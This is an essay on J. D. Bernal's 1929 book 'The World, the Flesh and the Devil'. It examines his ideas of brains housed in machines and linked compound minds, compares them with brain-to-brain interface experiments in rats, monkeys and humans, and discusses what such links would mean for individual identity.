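# J. D. Bernal's compound minds and the fate of the individual in "The World, the Flesh and the Devil" (1929)

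## The 1929 essay and the brain in a machine

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish-born crystallographer, a physicist who used X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in solids. He was twenty-seven and working at Cambridge when he published his first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (Bernal, 1929), a short essay on the far future of humanity. In it he predicted that people would settle in hollow globes in space, replace most of their bodies with machinery and eventually join their brains together. He later held a chair of physics at Birkbeck College, London. In *Red Scientist*, Hilary Rose and Steven Rose (2017) credit his laboratories with groundwork for molecular biology and describe him as a lifelong Communist who wrote the essay before and while he was becoming a Marxist.

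The book belonged to a series called To-day and To-morrow. According to Saunders (2018), in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, the series began by accident. C. K. Ogden, president of a Cambridge debating society, invited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane to give a paper, then got the London firm Kegan Paul to publish it as *Daedalus* in 1923. It did well, so Ogden asked his friends for companion volumes, and by 1931 there were 110. Each author described the present state of a subject and projected its future, usually over the next fifty to a hundred years, but Bernal ignored that limit. He borrowed from Haldane, whose best-known prediction was that babies would grow in artificial wombs. The popular press noticed Bernal's book, and the historian Patrick McCray reports in *Worldly Devils* that the *Daily Herald* responded to it in February 1929 by announcing "NO MORE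 SEX!"

The title comes from medieval theology, where the world, the flesh and the devil are the three sources of temptation. In Bernal's version of these enemies, the world is the material universe, the flesh is the human body with its diseases and short life, and the devil is the mind's own desires, fears and stupidities.

### How Bernal predicted

Bernal begins by warning that prophets confuse the future they want with the future that is coming, and take accidents of their own society for permanent features of the universe. His guiding principle comes from Charles Lyell, the geologist who explained ancient rocks by forces still at work. Bernal reasons that if present forces can account for the past, they must also contain the future. He therefore considers only the uses of existing knowledge and of further knowledge along the same lines. He leaves out discoveries nobody has imagined, but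 admits that one of them might well change the whole course of development.

Another difficulty is that everything changes at once. An observer in 1929 could guess where surgery and chemistry were heading without knowing how fast either would get there or how they would affect each other. Bernal therefore follows one line of change at a time, pretending that the others stand still, and then combines the results. The combined picture must be consistent, so chemical control of life, for example, cannot arrive before the apparatus it requires. The book follows this plan, with a chapter each on the world, the flesh and the devil before he combines them in "Synthesis" and "Possibility".

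The method has a drawback when applied to the brain in a machine. The chapter on the body assumes that the mind stays the same, and Bernal waits two chapters to ask whether a mind could stay the same after losing its body.

Before describing the new body, Bernal warns that surgery and biochemistry are too young for exact prediction, and that his account "must be taken rather as a fable". In the last chapter he writes that the whole scheme, "or something like it", has "about an even chance" of coming true. These statements are compatible, since the first is about the details and the second about the general direction. But even odds is a very strong claim for a programme that runs from artificial organs to the colonization of space. Bernal supports it with an argument about social causes, chiefly the growing power of scientists, and never estimates the chance of any single step.

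### From a long life to the operating table

Bernal saw two ways to change the human body. One was to alter heredity, which Haldane favoured. Bernal thought this was slow and ultimately limited by what flesh and blood can do. The other was to alter the living body directly, which people had been doing in a sense ever since an ape-like ancestor picked up a stone. Clothes and spectacles already work as parts of the body, but they stay outside the skin. The decisive step would be to build foreign material into living tissue.

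Bernal wanted this because he thought the body wasted energy. In a civilized worker, he wrote, the limbs are "mere parasites" that consume nine-tenths of the energy in food and demand exercise as a kind of blackmail. An animal needs limbs to find food and organs to turn the food into blood, but in a being that lives mainly by thinking, most of the body serves only to keep the brain alive.

The story starts with the best that ordinary medicine could achieve, when people live to a hundred and twenty on average but still die. Sooner or later an eminent physiologist breaks his neck or wears out his body, and has to choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. Bernal expects him to keep the brain. As evidence that this is possible, Bernal says that someone has already done the experiment on a dog, which is "three-quarters of the way" to doing it on a human being.

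He gives no name or date for the dog experiment, but it was most likely the work of two Soviet physiologists, Sergei Brukhonenko and Sergei Chechulin, who kept dogs' severed heads alive with a blood pump. According to Salon's *Russians who raised the dead* (2013), an extract from a book by Frank Swain, two electric pumps drew used blood from the head into a glass chamber, which warmed it and added oxygen, and then sent it back. The early version was not airtight, so the blood eventually clotted, but in 1925 Brukhonenko could keep a head alive for about a hundred minutes. The following year, according to *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, he stopped a whole dog's heart and used the same device to maintain its circulation for two hours.

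The dates just allow Brukhonenko's work to have been Bernal's source. It became a sensation after a Soviet congress in 1928, and *Between Air and Artery*, a history of heart-lung machines, notes that his group also published in French-language journals from 1928–29. The American report of a head that lived for three and a half hours appeared too late, in February 1929, when Bernal's book was already in the headlines. Another possible source is a proposal by a physiologist named Heymans, summarized in *A new physiological experience* (1927), to separate a dog's head from its trunk except for the vagus nerves, which run from the brain to the heart and lungs, and to feed the head with blood from a second animal. Bernal's later description calls for an artificial heart and lungs, which suggests that he drew on Brukhonenko's work in Moscow, but this is an inference.

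The Moscow experiment showed less than Bernal needed. Ivanyushkin, Reznik and Popova (2019), in *Sergei Brukhonenko*, quote the paper that the two men published in 1928. They had restored signs of life in heads that had been dead for eight to twenty minutes, and they were sure that nerves, parts of the central nervous system, some sense organs and some muscles were functioning. They asked whether all of this could be called life, but left the question open because physiology had no clear definition of what is alive. Bernal, by contrast, wrote that a brain with fresh blood of the right composition is alive, and that to be alive is to think. A dog's head that reacts for up to three hours doesn't support the claim that to be alive is to think. It was also a whole head, with its own eyes and ears, and its nerves were not connected to any machine.

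Bernal saw that bare survival would be worthless. He joked that only "a Brahmin philosopher" would want to be a brain alone with its meditations, and he considered a permanent loss of contact with the world as good as death. His remedy was to have surgeons connect the brain's nerves to apparatus that sends signals in or picks them up, which should be possible because nerve impulses are electrical. For readers who found the broken neck far-fetched, he offered a slower route, in which surgeons put spare nerves in a healthy body to new uses. Nerves that now carry sensations of heat, cold or pain might be used to sense radio waves, X-rays or electric current.

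### The cylinder and its borrowed limbs

Bernal thought the operation could become the normal last stage of life if the first patients found their existence tolerable. A person would begin in one of Haldane's artificial wombs, then spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, a period he calls the larval stage. This stage would be pleasant, with dancing, poetry and love-making and no obligation to be useful. Next would come the chrysalis, "a complicated and rather unpleasant process" in which surgeons would rework the existing organs and graft on the new ones. The patient would then go through re-education, learning what the new senses mean and practising with the new limbs. Human surgeons would do the early operations, but people who had been through the change would later control the medical profession.

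Bernal's "mechanized man" is a human brain that lives in a case and works through artificial senses and limbs. He describes a model built for scientific work and declines to guess what shapes people might choose for beauty. The case is a short cylinder of rigid fibrous material. Inside, the brain lies in a liquid like the fluid that surrounds it in the skull, kept at a constant temperature. Its arteries and veins connect to an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside the case. Parts of that system might be living organs, arranged so that a failure in one would never cut off the brain's blood supply and repairs would not disturb the brain.

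The eyes and ears stay connected at the front of the cylinder. The eyes look into an optical box and can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. The organs of smell and taste become chemical detectors outside the cylinder, although Bernal worries that the brain and the organs of smell may be too closely joined for this to work. The manipulators resemble the appendages of a crab or lobster, with one general plan for everything from microscopic work to heavy lifting. Other organs let the brain repair its own equipment, and it would need outside help only if it lost consciousness. Such a being might live three hundred years, perhaps a thousand, but its brain cells would eventually wear out.

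Something similar had already appeared in the pulp magazines. In Francis Flagg's story "The Machine Man of Ardathia" (1927), a visitor from the future arrives sealed in a glass case and wired to machinery. Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, an extract from a 2019 book by the science writer Philip Ball, calls Bernal's ideas clearly indebted to such fiction. The resemblance is strong, but whether Bernal read the story is unknown. Ball also compares the cylinder to the "brain in a vat" of later philosophy, a thought experiment in which a brain receives false signals and takes them for the world. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* points out that Bernal wants to give the brain more of the real world than five senses can deliver, rather than deceive it. It also observes that he never imagines anything other than a human brain producing thoughts.

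Some of the equipment outside the cylinder, such as the apparatus for walking or flying, attaches only when the owner needs it. Most of the rest never attaches. Bernal imagines a brain operating distant cameras, microphones, chemical detectors, touch sensors and manipulators, which he says belong to a person only "temporarily", while that person is using them. Somebody else could operate them just as well. Since a brain can sense and act at a distance, it has little reason to travel, and most mechanized men would stay in one safe place.

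Bernal's scheme changes what counts as a person's body. An ordinary hand belongs to one person even when idle, and nobody else can feel with it, but a remote hand can be part of one person in the morning and another in the afternoon. A person's body becomes whatever their brain is operating, so only their brains distinguish two people. Bernal then connects one brain to another, which weakens that distinction too.

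### Would it be worth doing?

In a note on this passage signed CRS, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Bernal's case for the mechanized man "balderdash". He argues that a brain in a box would have no physical advantage, because flexible machines would serve a normal human being just as well. It would have no mental advantage either, because the brain is the same, and it would probably work worse. The brain evolved together with the body, and fever and drunkenness show that disturbing one disturbs the other. Shalizi expects the "box-men" to go insane or suffer badly distorted emotions. He adds that if tools already count as part of the human species, as Bernal says, the species can evolve through its tools without changing the body.

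Bernal anticipated the first objection, conceding that a surgically transformed man might at first perform worse than a healthy one, though he would still "be better off than a dead man". His main reply is that human physiology and psychology must become the limit on progress "sooner or later", and that the mechanized man will then pull ahead. He doesn't argue for the "must". The closest he comes is an earlier claim that people will soon have to control machines for which two hands and two feet are too few, and that steering them by will alone would be far simpler. That is a fair reason to connect nerves to machines, but a person could have the connection and keep the body. The remote organs weaken Bernal's case, since equipment that any brain can pick up and put down is already a tool outside the body. I think most readers would agree that Shalizi has the better argument, except in the case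 Bernal started from, the patient whose body is failing. That patient's alternative to the cylinder is death, and even Shalizi allows that the cylinder may be better.

Bernal and Shalizi are closer on madness than Shalizi's tone suggests. In "Synthesis", the chapter where he returns to the postponed question, Bernal says that the human mind has always evolved in the company of a body, and that the links between them must be more intricate than anyone can imagine. He expects even faultless surgery to have far-reaching effects on the mind, which nobody will be able to predict when the surgeons begin. He also expects people to go ahead regardless. The consequences may "wreck the whole organism", or they may bring a large gain in mental power. Bernal therefore shares Shalizi's premise but declines to say which outcome will follow, and he offers no positive evidence that the mind inside a mechanized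 man would be sane.

Rose and Rose object to the ambition itself, reading the essay as a future in which human beings evolve into "nothing other than disembodied intelligences". They find this ironic because Bernal had many lovers and believed in sexual freedom, yet he and his executors held back much of the material on his private life from the archives for fifty years, so the public record also leaves out the body. The criticism is fair in that Bernal called limbs parasites and promised his patients an existence "purely mental". It is less fair on sexuality, which Bernal includes in the larval stage and doubts anyone could suppress afterwards. He expects part of it to go into research and a much larger part into art. But he never considers that people might miss the body for its own sake after a century of pleasures such as dancing.

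### What Bernal still believed in 1968

Bernal wrote a new foreword in November 1968 for an edition published in 1970. He said he still had "a great attachment" to the book because it held the seeds of ideas he had worked on all his life, and he thought it was still valid in its own right. Energy supplies had grown far beyond his predictions, and rockets had made space travel real. He listed the laser and the electronic computer among the triumphs he had not foreseen, and ranked the double helix of DNA above every other discovery in modern science.

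Bernal still considered the section on the devil, about human desires and fears, the most important, although he now found its language too Freudian. He noted that memory appeared to have a chemical basis. He neither defended nor withdrew his idea of the brain in its cylinder. He thought the "synthetic" chapters at the end needed the most alteration. Those chapters contain both his warning about wrecking the organism and his estimate of an even chance.

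## How separate brains would become one mind

Bernal thought the mechanized man was only an apparent break with evolution, and he saw a "much more fundamental break" in the equipment that makes such a man possible. If surgeons can join a nerve ending to an electrical device, he reasoned, they can also join it to a brain cell in another person. The connection is electrical, so it would work as well through "the ether" (by radio) as along a wire. People would first use it to transfer thoughts better, which he expected the co-operative thinking of the future to require, but he wrote that "it cannot stop here." Links between two or more minds would become more and more permanent until the brains functioned as one organism, a compound mind. Its members would soon divide the work. Some might keep the others in good order, while others specialized in receiving signals from the senses. They might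 also differ in rank, and Bernal called the resulting hierarchy a complex mind.

Going from connecting a nerve to connecting a brain cell is a bigger step than Bernal suggests. A nerve from the eye carries a known kind of signal to a known place, so a surgeon can tell what to connect to it. But the meaning of a single brain cell's activity depends on the thousands of other cells it connects with, and no two brains have the same wiring. A wire between two cells would therefore carry impulses but not necessarily a thought. Bernal does allow his mechanized men a period of re-education to make sense of their new organs. Linked brains might learn each other's signals in the same way, but he doesn't say so. He also gives no reason why a link should become permanent, and the ability to telephone each other at any hour doesn't keep people permanently connected.

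### The density test

Bernal says the members of a compound mind would always keep "a certain individuality", because the network of cells inside one brain is denser than the network between brains. He adds that each brain would be occupied mainly with its own development and communicate with the others only for some common purpose.

Density is an appealing test of whether brains are separate because someone could in principle count the connections. It also makes separateness a matter of degree. Two brains with a handful of links are like two people on the telephone, and each added link brings them closer to being one brain. Bernal doesn't say how many links a compound mind needs, or how many would end its members' individuality. His claim that the minds would "always" keep some individuality holds only if nobody ever makes the connections between brains as dense as those within them.

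The ordinary human brain shows the weakness of the test. The corpus callosum, the main bundle joining its two halves, contains roughly 200 million nerve fibres. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion nerve cells, so only about one in eighty sends a fibre across. Each half is therefore far more densely connected within itself than to the other. By density alone, every healthy person would already be a compound mind. Bernal's remark about occupation works better here, since the two halves normally work together rather than developing separately and communicating only now and then. Sparse connections let the members of a group differ, but whether they do depends on how they use those connections.

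### Slow time and "angels"

Bernal expected complex minds to perceive on scales that individuals cannot. They could alter their sense of time, so that geological change would look like movement and the fastest vibrations in nature would separate into distinct events. In "Synthesis" he traces this power back to animals. Even a monkey's present includes a little of the past and future, up to about a second, and a tennis player treats the place where the ball is about to be as part of the present. Memory has since extended the human present further into the past, and science is starting to extend it into the future. For mechanized man, the present might include centuries. Bernal's idea is that calculating a future event, as an astronomer does with an eclipse, would become as immediate as the tennis player's sense of where the ball will be.

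The mechanized man's remote sense organs would also travel further. Bernal imagines mechanical agents entering the interior of the Earth, the stars and living cells, where no organic body could survive. He calls them "angels", and expects the group to use them to observe stars and direct their motions. He doesn't explain how any instrument could survive inside a star. The angels have no minds of their own. A small number of brains do the thinking, using very little energy and keeping in touch by radio while their instruments spread over immense distances.

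### Rats, monkeys and a falling block

More than eighty years passed before anyone built a working brain-to-brain interface, which records a signal from one brain and delivers it to another. Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues described linked pairs of rats in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013). One rat, the encoder, pressed whichever of two levers a light indicated, while 32 electrodes recorded from the part of its brain that controls movement. A computer compared the number of nerve impulses with an average from earlier presses and converted the difference into electrical pulses in the brain of a second rat, the decoder. The decoder had already learned that many pulses meant the right lever and few meant the left.

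The decoder chose correctly in 64% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task the encoder used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was wide or narrow, and the decoder scored 62%. When the experimenters unplugged the cable, the scores fell to chance. Each message was a choice between two options, so it could carry at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. At 64% accuracy it carried about 0.06 of a bit, assuming that the errors fell evenly on both levers.

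The encoder received extra water whenever the decoder was right, and its brain signals became clearer after the decoder made a mistake. Pais-Vieira and colleagues concluded that the two animals had formed a more complex system than either alone. That fairly describes their behaviour, but the decoder influenced the encoder through its water supply, and no signal from the decoder's brain reached the encoder. A result from the whisker experiments is closer to Bernal's idea. Cells in the decoder's brain that responded to its own whiskers also responded to signals from its partner's whiskers. It is unknown whether the decoder felt anything like a second set of whiskers.

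Two years later Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, connected as many as four rats at a time and recorded from 15 to 66 nerve cells in each network. In the best-known task, the rats had to synchronize their brain activity to earn water. All four received the same electrical stimulus at the same moment, and no neural signals passed between them. When the network had to tell two stimuli apart, it scored 74%, against 61% for single rats, because a computer combined the recordings from cells in several brains.

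The memory task did pass signals from brain to brain. The experimenters gave one of two stimuli to the first rat, read its brain activity, and sent the result to a second rat, then a third, and finally back to the first. The rats passed the information correctly through all four steps in 35% of attempts, compared with about 6% expected by chance and 16% when single rats did all four steps. In a "weather forecasting" task, one rat received temperature changes and two others received changes in air pressure. This resembles the division of labour in a complex mind, but the experimenters assigned the jobs and a computer combined the answers by a fixed rule.

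Monkeys have come closer to dividing the work themselves. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper on connecting brains to computer networks, describes an experiment in which two monkeys used their brain signals to move the same virtual arm. One controlled its horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each monkey's brain came to respond less to the direction it didn't control. This is the kind of specialization Bernal predicted, on a very small scale, but the apparatus sent nothing from one brain to the other.

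The most often cited human experiment is BrainNet, which Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) tested on five groups of three people. Each group played a simplified version of Tetris, in which a player may need to turn a falling block to fill a gap. Two Senders could see the gap, but the Receiver, who had to decide whether to turn the block, could not. Each Sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic coil then delivered the answer to the Receiver's visual cortex. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash of light, which meant yes, and a weak pulse produced no flash, which meant no. The Senders could then see the Receiver's choice and send a second round of advice.

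The groups were right in 81% of trials, compared with 50% by guessing. In each group the software falsified one Sender's answers in ten of the sixteen trials, and the Receivers learned to trust the other Sender. Jiang and colleagues measured about a third of a bit per message from the reliable Sender and about a twentieth from the unreliable one. Safety rules required eight seconds between pulses, and a Sender's answer took about ten seconds to read, so even a perfect Sender could have sent at most about a tenth of a bit per second, compared with tens of bits per second in ordinary speech.

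BrainNet also shows that brain-to-brain signals can pass between people without merging their minds. The Receiver saw a flash that meant "turn the block" under an agreed code, and a prompt on the screen showed which Sender it came from. The three people cooperated much as they might have by signalling with torches and a code book.

### What has changed since, and what the gap means

The basic limits remained in 2026. In the most advanced recent experiment, reported in *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025), one person steered two mice with eight commands, each carrying at most three bits. The soft electrodes could turn a mouse with about five millionths of an ampere, between a tenth and a hundredth of what stiff electrodes need. Soft electrodes also matter for any lasting link because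 stiff ones damage the surrounding tissue. But the signals ran one way, and they made the mouse turn without conveying any thought.

Other recent work is consistent with this. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of future wireless links, still uses BrainNet as its example and presents an "Internet of Brains" as a vision for the future. Bentley (2026) writes in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?* that computers can roughly reconstruct scenes a person imagines, but nobody can put those scenes into another brain. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* raises the possibility of linking the implants of two stroke patients so that they can recover together, and describes this design, which remains a proposal, as fundamentally different from existing brain-to-brain work.

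If each of the corpus callosum's 200 million fibres carried just one bit per second, which is probably an underestimate, their combined rate would be two billion times BrainNet's best possible rate. Bernal's permanent link would have to transmit feelings and give its members shared memories, and no existing device is remotely close to doing that.

Nobody knows how much traffic would turn two minds into one, so the gap doesn't show that such a link is impossible or that it would need 200 million channels. Closing the gap would not be enough on its own. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the number of signals a device can handle, the information in those signals and what a person can meaningfully express or take in may grow at different rates. The two halves of a brain also develop in constant contact with each other, while two adult brains would have to start from different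 histories. Bernal's first step, the electrical connection, has held up well, but experiments have hardly begun to test whether enough connections would produce a compound mind.

### One intelligence or many?

Bernal calls the self of a whole group its corporate personality. In "Synthesis" he asks whether these group selves would join into larger and larger complexes "until there is only one intelligence", or whether many complexes would evolve separately and come into conflict. He writes that "spatial considerations" seem on the whole to favour many complexes. He doesn't explain the phrase, but he was probably thinking of the delay in communicating over long distances. Earlier in the chapter he equates one second of time with 180,000 miles of space, roughly how far light travels in a second.

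No signal can travel faster than light, so the distance between a group's members sets a minimum delay in their communication. Within a brain, the faster fibres carry a signal from one half to the other in about ten milliseconds, though thin fibres take much longer. The table uses ten milliseconds as the standard and shows how much thought would have to slow down for a more widely spread group to be as closely coordinated as a brain.

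| Distance between members | Time for light to cross | Multiple of 10 milliseconds | Time for a thought that takes a brain one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | about 4 | about 4 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 130 | about 2 minutes |
| Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | about 50,000 | about 14 hours |

The speed of light is no great obstacle to a group mind on one planet. A radio signal has to travel around the Earth, which takes somewhat longer than the table's figure, but the rats tolerated a longer delay. When Pais-Vieira and colleagues put the encoder rat in Brazil and the decoder rat in North Carolina, the average delay rose from 20 to 232 milliseconds and the decoder's score stayed at 62%. Light could cover that distance in about 22 milliseconds, so the equipment and the internet caused most of the delay. The rats took more than two seconds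 to respond, so a late message still had plenty of time to arrive.

A slower mind could tolerate longer delays in the same way. Members as far apart as the Earth and the Sun could think together if they accepted taking 14 hours over a one-second thought, and a being that saw geological change as movement might accept that pace. But the members would still have fast brains and near neighbours. A cluster around the Earth could hold a long discussion before a distant member's first comment arrived, and in an emergency it would have to act alone. Over time, each cluster would accumulate thoughts and decisions that the others had not shared. The density test leads to the same conclusion, because traffic within a cluster would be much heavier than traffic between clusters.

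Bernal was therefore right to lean towards many minds, at least for a humanity spread across space. He qualified his answer by allowing for "enormous increases in communications and in the capacity for rational conduct". Better communications could put more into each message but could not send it faster than light. Rational conduct might keep the many minds from fighting, but would not by itself make them one mind.

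### World Brain, global brain and linked AI

The idea of a group mind predates Bernal's essay. Wraith recounts in *Organism and Superorganism* that biologists before and during the First World War argued over whether an ant colony or a beehive was a single organism with a common mind, although no individual directed it. The novelist H. G. Wells had a lifelong interest in the subject, but in his wartime writings he held that human thought could be unified only from a centre. Bernal went beyond the biologists' analogy by proposing a physical mechanism, a wire or radio link from cell to cell.

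Wells's own project had no such mechanism. In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) complained that the world's knowledge was scattered among universities and experts who could not apply it to public affairs. One of his examples was the peace conference at Versailles, which he thought had used only a small fraction of the political and economic wisdom then available. He wanted a worldwide organization of knowledge and education that would form "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself". Its members would still read, teach and argue as people with separate brains. The two schemes share little beyond the metaphor, and Wells's preface makes his case without mentioning Bernal.

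Later theories of a "global brain" treat people and computers on the internet as something like the nerve cells of a planetary nervous system. Like Bernal, their proponents expect intelligence to emerge from the connections, but the people in a global brain communicate through screens and language. It is unclear whether Bernal influenced these theories. The brain-to-brain researchers seem to have developed their ideas independently of him. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on the global brain but not Bernal.

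Some AI systems now come closer to Bernal's direct link, because one language model can read another's stored internal state without any text passing between them. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of the same model this way. Each copy had a private instruction about choosing a delivery service, such as "fastest" or "most reliable". The receiving copy could always report a fact that only its partner had been told. But when asked for its own instruction, it gave its partner's about half the time. It never made this mistake when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

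The comparison with brains is loose, because a program's answers are not evidence of experience. Still, Xu opens by asking whether two brains wired together would know their own thoughts, and the result bears on the density test. A thin channel of text kept the two copies distinct, and a direct link confused them, as Bernal's reasoning would suggest. But when Xu placed the partner's memory in front of the receiver's own instead of overlapping the two, the errors fell from 49% to 5% in one model and only to 43% in another. Both arrangements shared the same amount of content, so how the memories were joined mattered as well as how much was shared. Xu's introduction refers to BrainNet but doesn't mention Bernal.

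## What would become of the individual

Bernal gives two accounts of how a permanent link between minds would affect the people in it. In his chapter on the body, he writes that the minds "would always preserve a certain individuality". Two chapters later, in "Synthesis", he writes that "the very existence of the ego would be impaired for the first time". In the Freudian language he liked, the ego is roughly a person's sense of being a separate self.

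The passages conflict less than they seem to. An impaired ego still exists, and Bernal writes in the next sentence that "some kind of equilibrium" will have to be found between each partial personality (the self of one member) and the corporate personality, which requires both to exist. In the earlier chapter, too, the barriers between minds come down, yet "continuity of individual development would not be lost". The difference in tone comes partly from Bernal's method, because he lets the mind change along with the body only in "Synthesis". The later passage is therefore better evidence of his considered view.

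Bernal could describe the equilibrium only by comparison. People already live with a conflict between the ego and their sexual impulses, which push it out of its isolation toward another person or a group. The comparison suggests that the tension would last rather than be settled, but it gives no rule for resolving disagreements, such as when the group wants a member to spend a century watching one star and the member would rather not. Bernal therefore predicts a weakened individual more clearly than a vanished one, but he doesn't say how weak. He suggests that consciousness itself may vanish, but only at the far end of his sequence, long after brains have joined.

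At least one early reader thought Bernal had abolished the individual altogether. In *The Man of the Future*, an unsigned review in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* of 21 December 1929, the reviewer wrote that the "separate individuality" of linked brains "will in time disappear", and concluded that "the end is negation." This misreads Bernal on the linked brains. The reviewer also complained that Bernal failed to distinguish brain from personality, seemed at times to know it, and could not deal with the difficulty through observational science. This complaint is much better and applies most directly to Bernal's promise of immortality.

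### A group that outlives its members

Bernal thought that mechanized men would still die after some centuries, but that a compound mind would survive unless a catastrophe destroyed it. New brains would replace old ones, and each member's memories and feelings would pass "almost completely to the common stock" before death.

If a compound mind has 100 members who each live 500 years, and their deaths are evenly spread, one member dies every five years. The other 99 carry on while a newcomer settles in. Half of the founders are left after 250 years, and none after 500.

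The founders' brains are all dead, but the group has survived as an orchestra survives its players. Its claim to have survived is stronger than an orchestra's, because its members remember the early years from the inside. At this stage, the founders' memories can only be kept in the brains of other members, so a memory must move again whenever its holder dies. If each memory has one holder at a time and each transfer preserves 95% of it, about 60% is left after ten transfers, or 5,000 years. Keeping copies in several brains would slow the loss but take up room. Twenty members die each century, so after 10,000 years the group would have to fit the memories of 2,000 dead members into 100 living brains. It would have to forget most of them or store them somewhere else. Bernal does later expect artificial living material to take over memory.

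The group's immortality also changes what Bernal means by survival. He told the physiologist with the broken neck that "it is brain that counts", meaning that a person survives if the brain does. In the compound mind, the brain dies and the memories are supposed to carry the self forward. By the first standard, the founders are dead after 500 years and their successors have inherited their memories. Bernal partly concedes this may seem "only a way of cheating death", but replies that each brain will feel itself part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical member of a religious sect. That feeling might make dying easier, but the individual would still die.

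### Survival by degrees

The British philosopher Derek Parfit offers Bernal a better defence in *Personal Identity* (1971). He argues that the question "Will it be me?" sometimes has no answer, and that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links that can be stronger or weaker. He uses "connectedness" for direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A woman of eighty who has forgotten her childhood may remember being forty, when she still remembered being ten. She is continuous with the girl of ten but only weakly connected to her.

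By this account, the group in year 500 is continuous with the group in year 0, but its connections to the founders keep weakening. Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories and characters slowly fade and change. They would have a reason to call themselves immortal, but he thinks it more accurate to describe each as a series of selves. Bernal's "immortal" group would be a series of this kind. A founder would survive in it to the extent that their memories, plans and character still had some effect, and would survive only slightly if just the memories remained.

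Parfit also considers fusion, in which two people fall unconscious and wake up as one. If one likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. If one hates red hair and votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the new person is a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. Parfit says this is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, and that only "the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death.

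His reassurance works less well for large groups. Each partner in a fusion of two supplies half of the resulting mind, but someone who fuses with 99 others supplies about a hundredth, and any preference the rest oppose will hardly count. Joining an old and crowded mind could come close to death even on Parfit's scale, unless the members stayed partly separate, as Bernal expected.

A more basic reply is that a dying founder may care less about whether any memories last than about whether they will experience anything more, and that seems to be a yes-or-no matter. Parfit admits that he cannot disprove this belief, only make it look implausible. His main argument relies on a case in which surgeons transplant each half of a living brain into a new body, and it is hard to call that death when the same tissue goes on thinking. Bernal's founders leave no living tissue behind, so the argument that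 they survive is weaker.

### Albert, Bob and Albob

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe something very close to Bernal's compound mind, though they do not cite him. They expect that a direct link between two brains would need at least millions of connections and would produce one mind with a single focus of attention. They propose an "exocortex" to allow several trains of thought at once. This is an artificial extension that a brain would learn, over months or years, to use as part of itself. People who connected their exocortices could think separately while drawing on one store of memories, which is close to what Bernal wanted.

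Even so, Sotala and Valpola conclude that the boundaries of identity "will necessarily fade". If Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", Albob remembers both lives and may well feel like both men. Under some theories of identity he is both, while under others he is a new person and Albert and Bob no longer exist. Each further merger weakens the sense of being anyone in particular. In the extreme case, people share nearly all their memories and can be told apart only by their basic goals.

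"Necessarily" is too strong, because a group that kept track of where its memories came from could share a great deal without its members losing track of who they were. Parfit points out in his paper that a person who began to receive other people's memories would stop assuming that every memory was his own. Instead of "I did that", he would think "Someone, probably I, did that", and might have to work out who it was. Xu's linked language models also support this view, since their confusion depended partly on how their memories were joined.

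Sotala and Valpola make a stronger argument based on competition. Minds that don't care about preserving their identity will join others more readily, and if joining brings an advantage they may come to dominate, much as bacteria benefit from trading genes without protecting a "genetic identity". But the argument is strongest for software minds, because a successful one can be copied many times. Bernal's recruits spend sixty years or more in an ordinary body first, so selection among them would be very slow.

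### Ecstasy, and who controls it

Bernal also promised that the living members of a compound mind would enter "a state of ecstasy in the literal sense", from the Greek for standing outside oneself. He wrote that however intensely people feel now, the limits of their individuality keep them out of each other's minds. In a compound mind, feelings would pass directly from one member to another, and members would share their memories.

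The philosophers Danaher and Petersen make a modern case for compound minds in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*. The members of what they call a broad hivemind form a further agent but remain agents themselves. In a narrow hivemind, they dissolve into the collective and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen regard the difference as one of degree. They argue that people value intimacy and that having separate minds always limits it, so a hivemind could provide a more perfect kind. Some may object that intimacy requires two people. They reply that a broad hivemind would still contain separate people, and that it is debatable whether intimacy requires separateness.

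Bernal's version of ecstasy seems to require that members stay partly separate, because he wanted feeling to reach another mind, and a completely merged mind has no other member to reach. His two promises are therefore in tension. The group best preserves a dying member if it has already absorbed nearly everything in that member's mind, but living members enjoy each other most if they still have something of their own to share.

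Bernal also expected feeling to come under deliberate control. A mechanized or corporate man would bring on whatever mood suited the task at hand. Bernal thought this power would be "excessively dangerous" for people as they are, because most of them would settle for more or less permanent bliss. He trusted that the man of the future would "probably have discovered that happiness is not an end of life."

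Bernal doesn't say who would set the moods. If the members who keep the others in good order also managed their feelings, they could make anyone content with any treatment, and that contentment would no longer show that the equilibrium was fair. He doesn't discuss this danger, though it threatens the individual more seriously than shared memory does.

### Split brains and joined twins

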